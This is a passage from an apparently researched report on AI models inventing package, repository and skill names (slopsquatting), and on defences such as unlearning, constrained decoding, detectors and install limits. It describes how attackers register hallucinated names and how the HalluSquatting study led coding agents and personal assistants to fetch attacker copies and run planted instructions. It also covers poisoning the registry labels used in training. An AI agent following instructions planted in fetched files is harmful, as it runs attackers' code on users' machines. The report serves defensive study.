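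Churilov places the five models level with the best commercial models of 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo had a rate of 3.59% and the commercial average was 5.2%. But the two studies collected package names differently. Spracklen and colleagues got almost four mentions per code sample, nearly all from follow-up questions that asked the model to list packages. Churilov asked no follow-up questions, and his figures imply only about 0.7 mentions per answer. The similar percentages therefore don't show whether the best models have improved.

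Churilov also concludes that open models have caught up, because DeepSeek V3.2's rate is close to that of the commercial models, while open models averaged 21.7% in 2024. The difference in method doesn't easily explain such a large gap. However, some of the improvement may come from size, since DeepSeek V3.2 has 671 billion parameters and the open models in the 2024 table had at most 34 billion.

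### Why the figures fell

The new checks lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 that Churilov removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were packages that already existed when the model named them, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. The other 12 were unclear cases and a spelling variant.

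Import names, such as `cv2` for the package `opencv-python`, were the largest source of error for all five models. Churilov now accepts an import name if a public list matches it to a real package and the model never used it in an install command. The list covers only about 1,157 import names, so some correct lines probably still count as errors, which would raise the Python rates but not the JavaScript ones.

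The earlier versions had also compared names with package lists from 2025, so packages published between then and the test looked invented. In October 2026, OpenSSF (2026), a foundation for open-source security, still listed the old range in the summary of a conference talk.

### Names that all five models invent

The corrected list has 104 names that all five models invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. They are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but about 42% of all mentions of invented names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of any of the five models.

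Outsiders can't register some of these names. Four of the npm names belong to a scope that an organisation already owns. After reviewing an earlier list, the security company Socket judged the other 12 available. PyPI's security team reported that its rules left 41 of the Python names on that earlier list open to registration, but did not say which. Churilov has not estimated how many names on the corrected list are available.

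Most invented names are less widely shared. On average, a pair of models shared 22% of their combined invented names. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlapped most, at 34%, possibly because they had similar training data or form names in similar ways.

### What the rates leave out

Spracklen and colleagues released the prompts in January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower the rates of invented names. The prompts also ask about packages and questions that were popular in 2023 or earlier, and later models have had years of additional text about these to train on. All five models invented names more often for the 2023 prompts than for the older ones. Prompts about packages from 2026 might produce higher rates, but Churilov did not test any.

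He also queried the models directly, without the package lookup tools that coding agents use. According to TrendAI's *Slopsquatting when AI agents hallucinate malicious packages*, agents such as Claude Code and Codex invent fewer dependencies when they can check names, but they still invent some.

Nobody seems to have repeated Churilov's study on the newer models that have replaced the five he tested. The closest evidence on later models comes from a test with different questions. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* covers about 37,000 requests to recommend an upgrade for a software component. Older models such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-5 made up a version number in about one in four recommendations, while the best newer model did so in about one in 16.

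Over the same period, the share of answers that advised no change rose from about 17% to 33%. The models made fewer mistakes partly because they recommended fewer upgrades. Sonatype sells a service that supplies the missing data. It tested versions of real packages, but a falling error rate for package names could have the same cause, so a study should report how often a model declines to name any package.

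### When the prompt supplies the name

How often a model invents package names depends heavily on what the user asks. *Names Can Hurt*, an August 2026 study of models that people can run on their own computers, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Its two researchers wrote 300 Python requests, ranging from routine tasks to deliberate traps. Some traps named a made-up package, and others asked for something like the newest and most capable library for a task. A detection tool checked the packages in the model's answers, and the model got a second try if the tool flagged any.

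The tool still flagged a package after the second try in 0 to 10% of cases for groups of routine requests, and in 40 to 73% for groups of leading requests. Some groups contained only five or ten requests, so their individual rates are rough, but the difference between the two kinds of request is large.

These rates include more than hallucinated names, because the tool also flagged existing packages with suspicious details, such as no link to a code repository. Half of its 179 flags were for packages that exist on PyPI, which the researchers describe as squats or poor imitations of well-known projects. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four of the study's examples and found all of them on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which formats text tables and was last released in November 2012. A user who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs `tabula-py`. Installing `tabula` for that purpose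 is still a mistake, but the package is too old to have been registered to exploit language models.

Many of the other flags may have been on correct code. `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage` account for 54 of the 90 flags on existing packages, and all six match the import names of well-known libraries. The tool read import lines as well as install commands, and it checked its list of import names only when PyPI had no package of that name. It could therefore have flagged a correct line such as `import faiss`, the same kind of error that Churilov had to remove from his results.

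Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave stronger evidence that leading prompts matter. They tested 17 open models, some of them from 2026, on impossible requests, including requests to use a nonexistent package. The models accepted the false name in 94% of cases for npm, 87% for Rust and 63% for PyPI. They accepted a misspelling of a real package's name in only 14% of cases, which fits the earlier finding that models tend to correct apparent typos.

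Even models with at least 80 billion parameters accepted missing npm and Rust packages 85% of the time, compared with 100% for the smallest models. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted all 22 of these names, although it had invented a name in only 2.7% of its answers to Churilov's prompts. To fail Churilov's test, a model had to invent a name, while here it only had to repeat a wrong one from the user.

Wording had some effect too. Across all the impossible requests, models failed 64% of the time when the user asked for an example for internal documentation, and about 43% of the time when the question sounded casual or like a learner's. Each request appeared in only one wording, so different tasks may explain part of the gap. Dasu and colleagues also counted an answer as a failure if it warned that the package might not exist but used it anyway.

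Rubino's *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting* included a newer commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. The prompt said that a teammate had recommended a package and asked for a one-line install command. Opus 4.7 gave the command for none of the 30 nonexistent packages, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it for 57% and GPT-5.4-mini for 67%. Rubino promotes a service that looks up packages for agents. The test used only one wording, and with 30 names, Opus 4.7's true failure rate on such prompts could still be around 10%.

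An attacker who registers a name that models invent can reach anyone who asks a model about the relevant task. If a model only repeats names that users supply, the attacker can reach only users who already have the wrong name, perhaps from a company's instructions or another model's answer.

### Repositories and skills

In July 2026, *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues) extended the attack from packages to code repositories and skills, which coding agents also fetch by name. The paper calls this HalluSquatting. The attacker registers a wrong address that a model is likely to produce for a popular project and puts instructions for the agent there. An agent that follows them may run the attacker's script on the user's machine.

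A GitHub address contains an owner and a project name, but a user may ask an agent to clone (copy) a project by name alone. The agent then has to find or guess the owner. Spira and colleagues asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for the command to clone each of 15 projects, asking each model 100 times per project.

The models gave a wrong address 92.4% of the time for ten projects created in 2025, but only 0.9% of the time for five created between 2013 and 2018. The researchers attribute the difference to training data, because the models identified the correct owner only for projects created before their training cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, always gave the right owner for two projects from early 2025, while both Gemini models got every recent project wrong.

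Popularity may also have helped models with the older projects. Each had more than 180,000 stars, compared with about 8,000 to 51,000 for the recent ones, so the training data probably mentioned them far more often. Comparing equally popular projects from different years would separate the effects of age and popularity. In practice the two effects occur together, which helps attackers because many people want a trending new project before any model has learned who owns it.

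An attacker can use a wrong address only if they can claim it. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the account named as the owner did not exist on GitHub, so anyone could have registered it. Models often produced such an address by using the project's name as the owner's. Many other answers named the account of an unrelated person or company, where an outsider cannot publish.

The 92.4% can't be applied to packages either. A package often shares its project's name, whereas the owner's name may have nothing to do with the project. Scoped npm packages are a closer match because they also need an owner's name.

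Agents that searched the web largely avoided the problem. In tests with the command-line version of the coding assistant Cursor, the agent chose the correct address in 93.4% of runs when it searched and 0.9% when it didn't. It skipped the search in about a third of all runs. Whether it searched depended on small changes in wording. With Gemini 3 Flash as the model, it searched 99% of the time when told to clone a project, but only 2% of the time when asked to print the command for cloning it.

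### From a wrong address to running code

Spira and colleagues then tested the whole attack. For the coding assistants, they registered the wrong address that models most often gave for one popular project. For the personal assistants OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, they used a skill from ClawHub, a public marketplace. The table shows how often each application fetched the attacker's copy and how often, overall, the attacker's code ran.

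| Application | Model | Attacker's copy fetched | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 25% |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 20% |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 65% |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 45% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 of 10 | 40% |
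| OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| ZeroClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| NanoClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

The coding assistants ran different models, so the table can't show which application is safest. Some assistants also needed a second, harmless question from the user, such as how to run the project, before they read the attacker's files.

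The personal assistants failed for a different reason. Each skill on ClawHub has a title and a separate identifier, and the assistant has to work out the identifier from the title. It sometimes dropped a word from the title, or built an identifier from a title that didn't match the skill's real identifier. Across 14 skills, OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an unregistered identifier in 127 of 140 attempts. But the researchers picked skills whose names were likely to cause this problem, so the rate for an average skill is probably much lower. For one of the 14, the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, the assistant tried to install the same wrong identifier in 38 of 40 attempts across four models.

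The researchers published only harmless copies and, according to their ethics statement, added the malicious parts on their own machines, so the results don't show whether GitHub or ClawHub would have caught a real attack. ClawHub replied that its automated scans block malicious skills, but said it was considering reserving identifiers that assistants are likely to get wrong. GitHub did not regard the attack as a security flaw in its platform, and Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that it fell outside their bug bounty programmes.

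### Who registers invented names

On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent his list of shared names to PyPI and Socket in confidence. The next day he accidentally uploaded it to a public code repository, where it stayed until 7 November. The mistake gave him a chance to study whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. Before checking any registrations, he wrote down how he would compare the published names with the unpublished ones.

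In about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%). They registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished names. The main, stricter comparison matched published names with unpublished names that exactly four of the models had invented and that were similar in length and frequency. In this comparison, people had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished names.

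The results show no sign that publication attracted registrations, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. It could reliably have detected only a rise from 1% to at least about 10.5%. An increase from 1% to 3% would still fit the results.

Two other features of the accident make any effect of publication harder to detect. Few people may have noticed the list, since an archived copy had only 20 downloads and one outsider copied the repository. PyPI's rules also blocked many of the published names. If they blocked fewer unpublished names, the comparison would underestimate the effect of publication.

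Little is known about who made the 25 registrations. One package contained malware, which npm removed. The only published name led to an empty package, and the owner of another placeholder described it as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, which could be malware, research or ordinary projects whose developers chose the same name by coincidence.

He also had no comparison group of equally plausible names that no model had suggested. Developers register new names all the time, and some would match a list of plausible invented names by chance. The 104 shared names were registered no more often than the rest, although attackers should have favoured them if they were choosing names by how often models produce them. Most of the 25 registrations may therefore have nothing to do with slopsquatting.

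### Names with a history of malware

The models also suggested at least 23 names that malicious packages had used. Ten were on PyPI, where the packages no longer exist. The other 13 were on npm, which had replaced the malware with placeholders before the models suggested the names.

Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting. This is doubtful for the npm names while the placeholders remain. The PyPI names would be more useful to an attacker if PyPI allowed someone to register them again.

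The finding shows that removing a malicious package from a registry doesn't stop models from recommending it. It doesn't show that the original attackers got the names from a model. They may have imitated a popular package, and a model may later have made a similar guess or learned the name from a report about the malware.

### Frequent mistakes and rare registrations

For most developers, the immediate risk from an invented name is small. Installing a package that doesn't exist normally produces an error, and Churilov confirmed only one malicious registration among more than 2,000 names in six months. His invention rates mostly measure how many opportunities attackers have, and few attackers seem to have used them so far.

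Attackers may have little reason to wait for a model's mistake when they can publish a working package and promote it, as in the PromptMink campaign. They may also not have looked for these names yet. A researcher was the first to register `react-codeshift`, almost three months after the name appeared in a public collection of skills. In the documentation test that Schneier described, a newly registered package was running on a company's machine within an hour. The names in that test came from written instructions, so it doesn't show how quickly a package with a model-invented name would reach a victim. It does show that agents can be ready to install whatever appears even when the registration rate is low.

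The risk could rise quickly even if models got no worse. In Churilov's data, 104 names account for about 42% of the invented mentions, so an attacker could cover a large share of them by registering whichever of those names are available. Each registration would also make the problem harder to measure, because a later study that checked only whether a package existed would count the attacker's package as a correct answer. A defence that learns from the registry which names are real would also accept the package.

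## 2024–2026: countermeasures and how they fail

Defenders can change the model, check the package names it writes, or limit what a machine installs. Most experiments have measured only how much a defence reduces invented names. Reducing them helps against slopsquatting but not against poisoned training data or planted text, where the attacker's package may already exist.

### Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning

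Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models invented packages, then used Python prompts to test three remedies on two of them, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B.

The retrieval defense started with the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI. Llama 2 wrote questions that each package could help answer, which produced a database of 65,000 statements, each linking a package to a subject. A program then added the five most relevant statements to each request before the model answered it.

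In self-checking, the model classified the packages it had just named as valid or invalid. If it classified one as invalid, it answered again without that package, up to five times. To fine-tune the models, the researchers removed the invented names from their earlier results and trained on the remaining 560,000 examples.

The table shows the share of package mentions that were invented.

| Method | DeepSeek | CodeLlama |
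|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three together | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Self-checking hardly helped CodeLlama, which tends to label any package name valid. Fine-tuning worked best but made the models worse at writing code. DeepSeek's score on the coding test HumanEval fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. This may be because the training examples asked for lists of packages instead of programs.

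*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports a larger loss for CodeLlama, from 18.3% to 4.3%, and that the fine-tuned models often ignored formatting instructions. In its own test of retrieval, DeepSeek's rate of invented names fell from 8.4% to 5.8%, but the rates for Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3 barely changed.

Retrieval also adds text to the model's input, and attackers could write some of that text if the database were built from every package's own description. The 2024 database covered only popular packages, which would keep out most attackers.

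### Adaptive unlearning

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to remove invented names without damaging the rest of the model. Their method, adaptive unlearning, trains a model on its own answers:

1. The researchers choose prompts that lead the model to name both real and invented packages. They used 20.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt and lists the packages it would need. A program looks up each name in a copy of PyPI's package list.
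3. The program sorts the tokens into valid package names, invented package names and everything else.
4. Training makes the valid names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the other tokens close to what the model wrote before. It passes over the same answers many times before the model writes new ones.
5. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds of new answers, the model rewords it. The new version must still require the same packages, so that the model learns more than how to answer one particular sentence.

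The total penalty that training tries to reduce is:

penalty = 1.00 × L(valid names) + 1.25 × L(invented names) + 1.00 × L(everything else)

The loss L is the usual −log p for valid names and everything else. For invented names, it is equivalent to log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p is the name's current probability, p₀ is its probability in the original model, and β sets the strength. With β = 1, this penalty starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.01 once the name is a hundred times less likely, so further training does little to lower the probability. Gradient ascent, a simpler method, has no such limit and can damage a model by continuing to lower it.

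The "everything else" term proved necessary. An early version that ignored those tokens severely damaged the model's coding ability.

| Model | Invented names before | Invented names after | Average coding score before | Average coding score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 21.2% | 2.6% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 16B | 27.8% | 6.1% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

The smaller model invented 88% fewer package names and lost no coding ability on average. The larger one invented 78% fewer, but its coding score fell by about four points. Gradient ascent left more invented names (7.2% and 13.8%) but barely changed either coding score, so for the larger model the choice of method depends on how much coding ability a developer will give up.

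Repetition and rewording both reduced the share of invented names. The model invented 13.8% of names after one pass over each set of answers and 4.0% after 14 passes. The rate was 10.7% without rewording, 3.9% with six rewordings per prompt, and 6.3% with ten.

However, the 40 test prompts were rewordings of the 20 training prompts, so the results show that the effect survives rewording but not that it extends to new programming tasks. The researchers also tested only Python and two models from one family.

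### Poisoned registry labels

Adaptive unlearning uses PyPI's package list to decide which names are valid. If an attacker registers an invented name before the researchers copy the list, the program labels it valid, and training makes the model more likely to write it. The attacker would have changed the model's weights without adding any documents to its training data, and nothing in the training process would reveal the problem. Spracklen and colleagues call this attack oracle poisoning because the "oracle" that supplies the labels is wrong.

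They describe this weakness but did not test it. They propose using a copy of the registry that someone has audited for malicious registrations, but the auditor would have to tell an attacker's package from an ordinary new one. Churilov found that people had registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months, so few labels would be wrong today. But an attacker could focus on the names that models repeat most often.

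A harmless registration can also make the training labels misleading. In one of the study's examples, training raised the probability of `wsgiref`, which the program had labelled valid. `wsgiref` comes with Python, so nobody needs to install it, but PyPI also has an old package of that name.

An older package list is safer. If the attacker registers a name after the researchers have copied the list, the list still correctly labels the name as invented, and the model learns to avoid it. However, an older list also labels more new legitimate packages as invented.

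*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* counts a package as valid only if it had a release before the model's training data ended. Attackers normally find invented names by querying a finished model, so most of their registrations would come too late to pass. A name invented by an older model could still pass if an attacker published a package under it before the cutoff.

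That study adds small sets of trainable weights to the five parts of a model that most affect its choice between real and invented package names. It tested three models on new prompts chosen because they usually produced invented names. The average rate of invented names fell from 44.2% to 15.3% when the models recommended packages, but only from 26.2% to 22.8% when they wrote code. In the code test, the unedited models translated the import lines into package names, so some of the remaining errors may come from that step.

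### Restricting names as the model writes

Liu and colleagues' PackMonitor restricts which tokens a model can choose while writing an install command, without changing the model's weights. At each step, it blocks every token that could not lead to a package name on its list, and it lets the model finish only when the name is complete. The list contained 706,618 names from PyPI.

In tests with five open models, PackMonitor eliminated invented package names, and answers took 1.07 to 1.28 times as long to generate. The elimination of invented names follows almost directly from the design, because PackMonitor allows only names on PyPI and the tests count those names as real. HumanEval scores did not change, but HumanEval rarely calls for an install command, so PackMonitor had little chance to affect them.

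Even with PackMonitor, the model can still name the wrong package. If it starts to write an invented name and PackMonitor blocks the ending, the model has to finish with a name on the list, which may belong to an unrelated package. If the list includes an attacker's package, PackMonitor doesn't stop the model from naming it. PackMonitor also doesn't restrict import lines.

Liu and colleagues tested only the full PyPI list, but they mention that a company could supply its own list of approved packages instead. This would keep an attacker's package out of the model's install commands even if poisoned training or planted text had led the model to prefer it.

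### When a package exists but is the wrong one

Checking that a package exists before installing it, the usual advice against slopsquatting, adds little protection at install time because installing a nonexistent package fails anyway. The check is more useful for keeping nonexistent names out of code and documentation, where they could remain until an attacker registers them.

A name passes the check once somebody has registered it. The check would have rejected `huggingface-cli` until Lanyado uploaded his empty package, and then accepted it, even if the package had contained malware.

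The check can also fail without an attacker. A developer who wants Haystack, a framework for building applications with language models, needs the package `haystack-ai`. If a model suggests `haystack` instead, the suggestion passes the check because that name exists on PyPI. Schipper found that the name belongs to a tool for searching data structures in a program's memory, last released in July 2017.

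A tool that looks up every import on npm can also flag correct code. For example, programs written with the web framework Ember import `@ember/service`, which is part of the package `ember-source` and has no npm entry of its own. The tool would report it as invented.

Schipper checked whether the 34 package names in a month of his own agents' install commands existed in the registries. Only one was missing, and it was a tool he had written and never published. An early version of his script had mistaken the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries" for package names, and all three were registered. His sample is small, but with millions of registered names, a successful lookup proves very little.

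### Scoring names and metadata

Several detectors from 2026 therefore also examine a package's metadata, such as its age, author and number of releases. *AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also compares the package's contents with those of the popular package it may be imitating. Its tool combines 18 signals, including the similarity of the two names, the packages' sizes and their code.

The table compares AgentGuard with the Bayesian detector from *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases a detector flagged. The Bayesian detector's rate is calculated from the study's other figures.

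| Detector | Test material | Targets caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGuard | 2,337 packages reviewed by security analysts | 64% of attacks | 14% |
| AgentGuard | 1,841 packages, mostly documented attacks | 92% of attacks | 5% |
| Bayesian detector, registry lookup only | 1,734 programs written by models | 88% of programs with invented names | 0.7% |
| Bayesian detector, with metadata | The same programs | 88% of programs with invented names | 1.3% |

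Li and colleagues cite a false-alarm rate of 28% for ConfuGuard, an earlier tool that doesn't examine package contents. AgentGuard's 14% is lower but would still overwhelm a registry's staff. If 100 of 100,000 new packages were attacks, then at the rates in the first row, AgentGuard would catch 64 of them and flag about 14,000 harmless packages.

AgentGuard also starts by looking for a popular package that the new one might imitate. Nearly half of the invented names in the 2024 study differed from every real name by at least six characters, so many slopsquatted packages may have no obvious original for comparison. Neither of AgentGuard's test collections consisted of slopsquatting attacks.

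The Bayesian detector flags packages first published in the previous 180 days if they have only one release, no named author or almost no description. This rule added ten flags, all for two packages that the researchers' own prompts had named. The study counts these as false alarms because both packages exist, but it doesn't establish whether either is malicious. Neither had an entry in a public malware database, so a scanner that relies on known malware would not have flagged them. The detector gave each a 30% chance of being a problem, which is meant to prompt a human review, not to block the package. The researchers chose that figure by judgement, not from data.

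The detector in *Names Can Hurt* gets 82% of its signal from the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub. A one-line rule using only these two facts worked as well as the full statistical model. But new legitimate packages often lack the same details, and the researchers expect the detector to flag them for months. They also warn that an attacker could supply convincing metadata, but they did not test this.

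An attacker can publish a package and wait until it no longer looks new. A detector that examined only the package the agent had chosen would probably have approved PromptMink's bait, because the malware was in the bait's dependencies.

### Limits on installation

Controls on installation apply regardless of why the model named the package, so they can help against all three routes. Nobody seems to have measured how many attacks they prevent, and the case for them is based on how they work and on past incidents.

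A company can let its machines install only packages on an approved list. If the list also covers transitive dependencies, this stops an attacker's package unless a reviewer has approved it by mistake. However, someone must review each package, and developers must wait when they need a new one. Spracklen and colleagues call such lists blunt and reactive because they need constant checking and updating, though Spracklen still recommended them, combined with fine-tuning, in his interview with Communications of the ACM. The list should specify versions as well as names, because the PromptMink attackers added malware to a bait package through an update.

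A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, including transitive dependencies, usually with a hash of each file. Machines that install strictly from the lockfile get the same files every time, so an attacker can't substitute a newer version or a public copy of an internal package. But a lockfile doesn't help when an agent adds the attacker's package for the first time, because the lockfile then records that package too and colleagues' machines install it. Projects also miss security fixes until someone updates the lockfile.

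A waiting period makes the installer ignore any version published too recently, to give others time to find malware. According to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026), the update tool Renovate introduced such a delay in 2019 because npm let authors withdraw a version within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already adopted it. Security became the main purpose in 2025 and 2026, when GitHub's update tool Dependabot and several package managers added delays. Stephane Robert's blog reports that pnpm, an alternative to npm, has imposed a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026, while npm's option is off by default.

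A one-day waiting period is often too short. The false `torchtriton` package reached PyTorch users for five days, so a week's wait could have blocked the whole attack, but a 24-hour wait could have blocked only the first day. One of PromptMink's malicious packages was still in use six weeks after its release. A slopsquatter can also wait for the period to end, since the model will keep suggesting the name. Waiting periods also delay security fixes, and the Dependabot study cites earlier research that links outdated dependencies to greater security risk.

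npm now blocks install scripts by default. This stops packages like PhantomRaven's from running code during installation, but not when a program loads them. GitHub notes that the block also applies to native builds, in which the developer's machine compiles part of a legitimate package from a language such as C++. Robert's blog warns that this will break automated builds for projects that depend on such packages.

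Disabling scripts did not always stop a dependency from running code, even during installation. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that a dependency fetched from a Git repository could contain a settings file that made npm run a different program in place of Git. npm therefore added a separate control for Git dependencies. Within a project, npm records in `package.json` which packages may run scripts, and colleagues can review the list there. Global installs and `npx` commands have no such file, so each approval applies only to the command in which the user gives it.

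Human approval interrupts the work, and users who get many requests may stop reading them. Its effect against planted rule files is unknown because Wang and colleagues tested without human approval. An approval request that shows the package's age, its owner and where the agent found the name would give the user more information than the name alone.

### Defences against the three routes

In the table, "tested" means an experiment measured the defence's effect on that route. "Advice" means the defence should help, based on reasoning rather than an experiment, and "no" means it does not address the route. Percentages show how far the share of invented names fell.

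| Defence | Training-data poisoning | Slopsquatting | Planted text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of real package names | No | Tested: 24% and 49% in the 2024 study | No | Little effect on some models |
| Self-checking | No | Tested: 3% and 19% | No | Models misjudge names they have invented |
| Fine-tuning on valid answers | No | Tested: 61% and 84% | No | Worse code |
| Adaptive unlearning | No | Tested: 78% and 88% | No | Names registered early count as valid |
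| Model editing | No | Tested: 65% for recommendations, 13% for code | No | Small effect on code |
| Allowing only registry names in install commands | No | Tested: 100% | No | Accepts an attacker's registered package |
| Checking that the package exists | No | Advice, but only before an attacker registers the name | No | Says nothing about what the package does |
| Scoring names and metadata | Advice | Advice; tested only on other kinds of package confusion and on invented names | Advice | False alarms for new packages |
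| Approved list | Advice | Advice | Advice | Constant review |
| Lockfile | Advice, for later installs | Advice, for later installs | Advice, for later installs | Also records a bad first choice |
| Waiting period | Advice | Advice | Advice | Attackers can wait, and fixes arrive late |
| Blocked install scripts | Advice | Advice | Advice | Code can run when a program loads the package |
| Human approval | Advice | Advice | Advice | Users may approve without reading |
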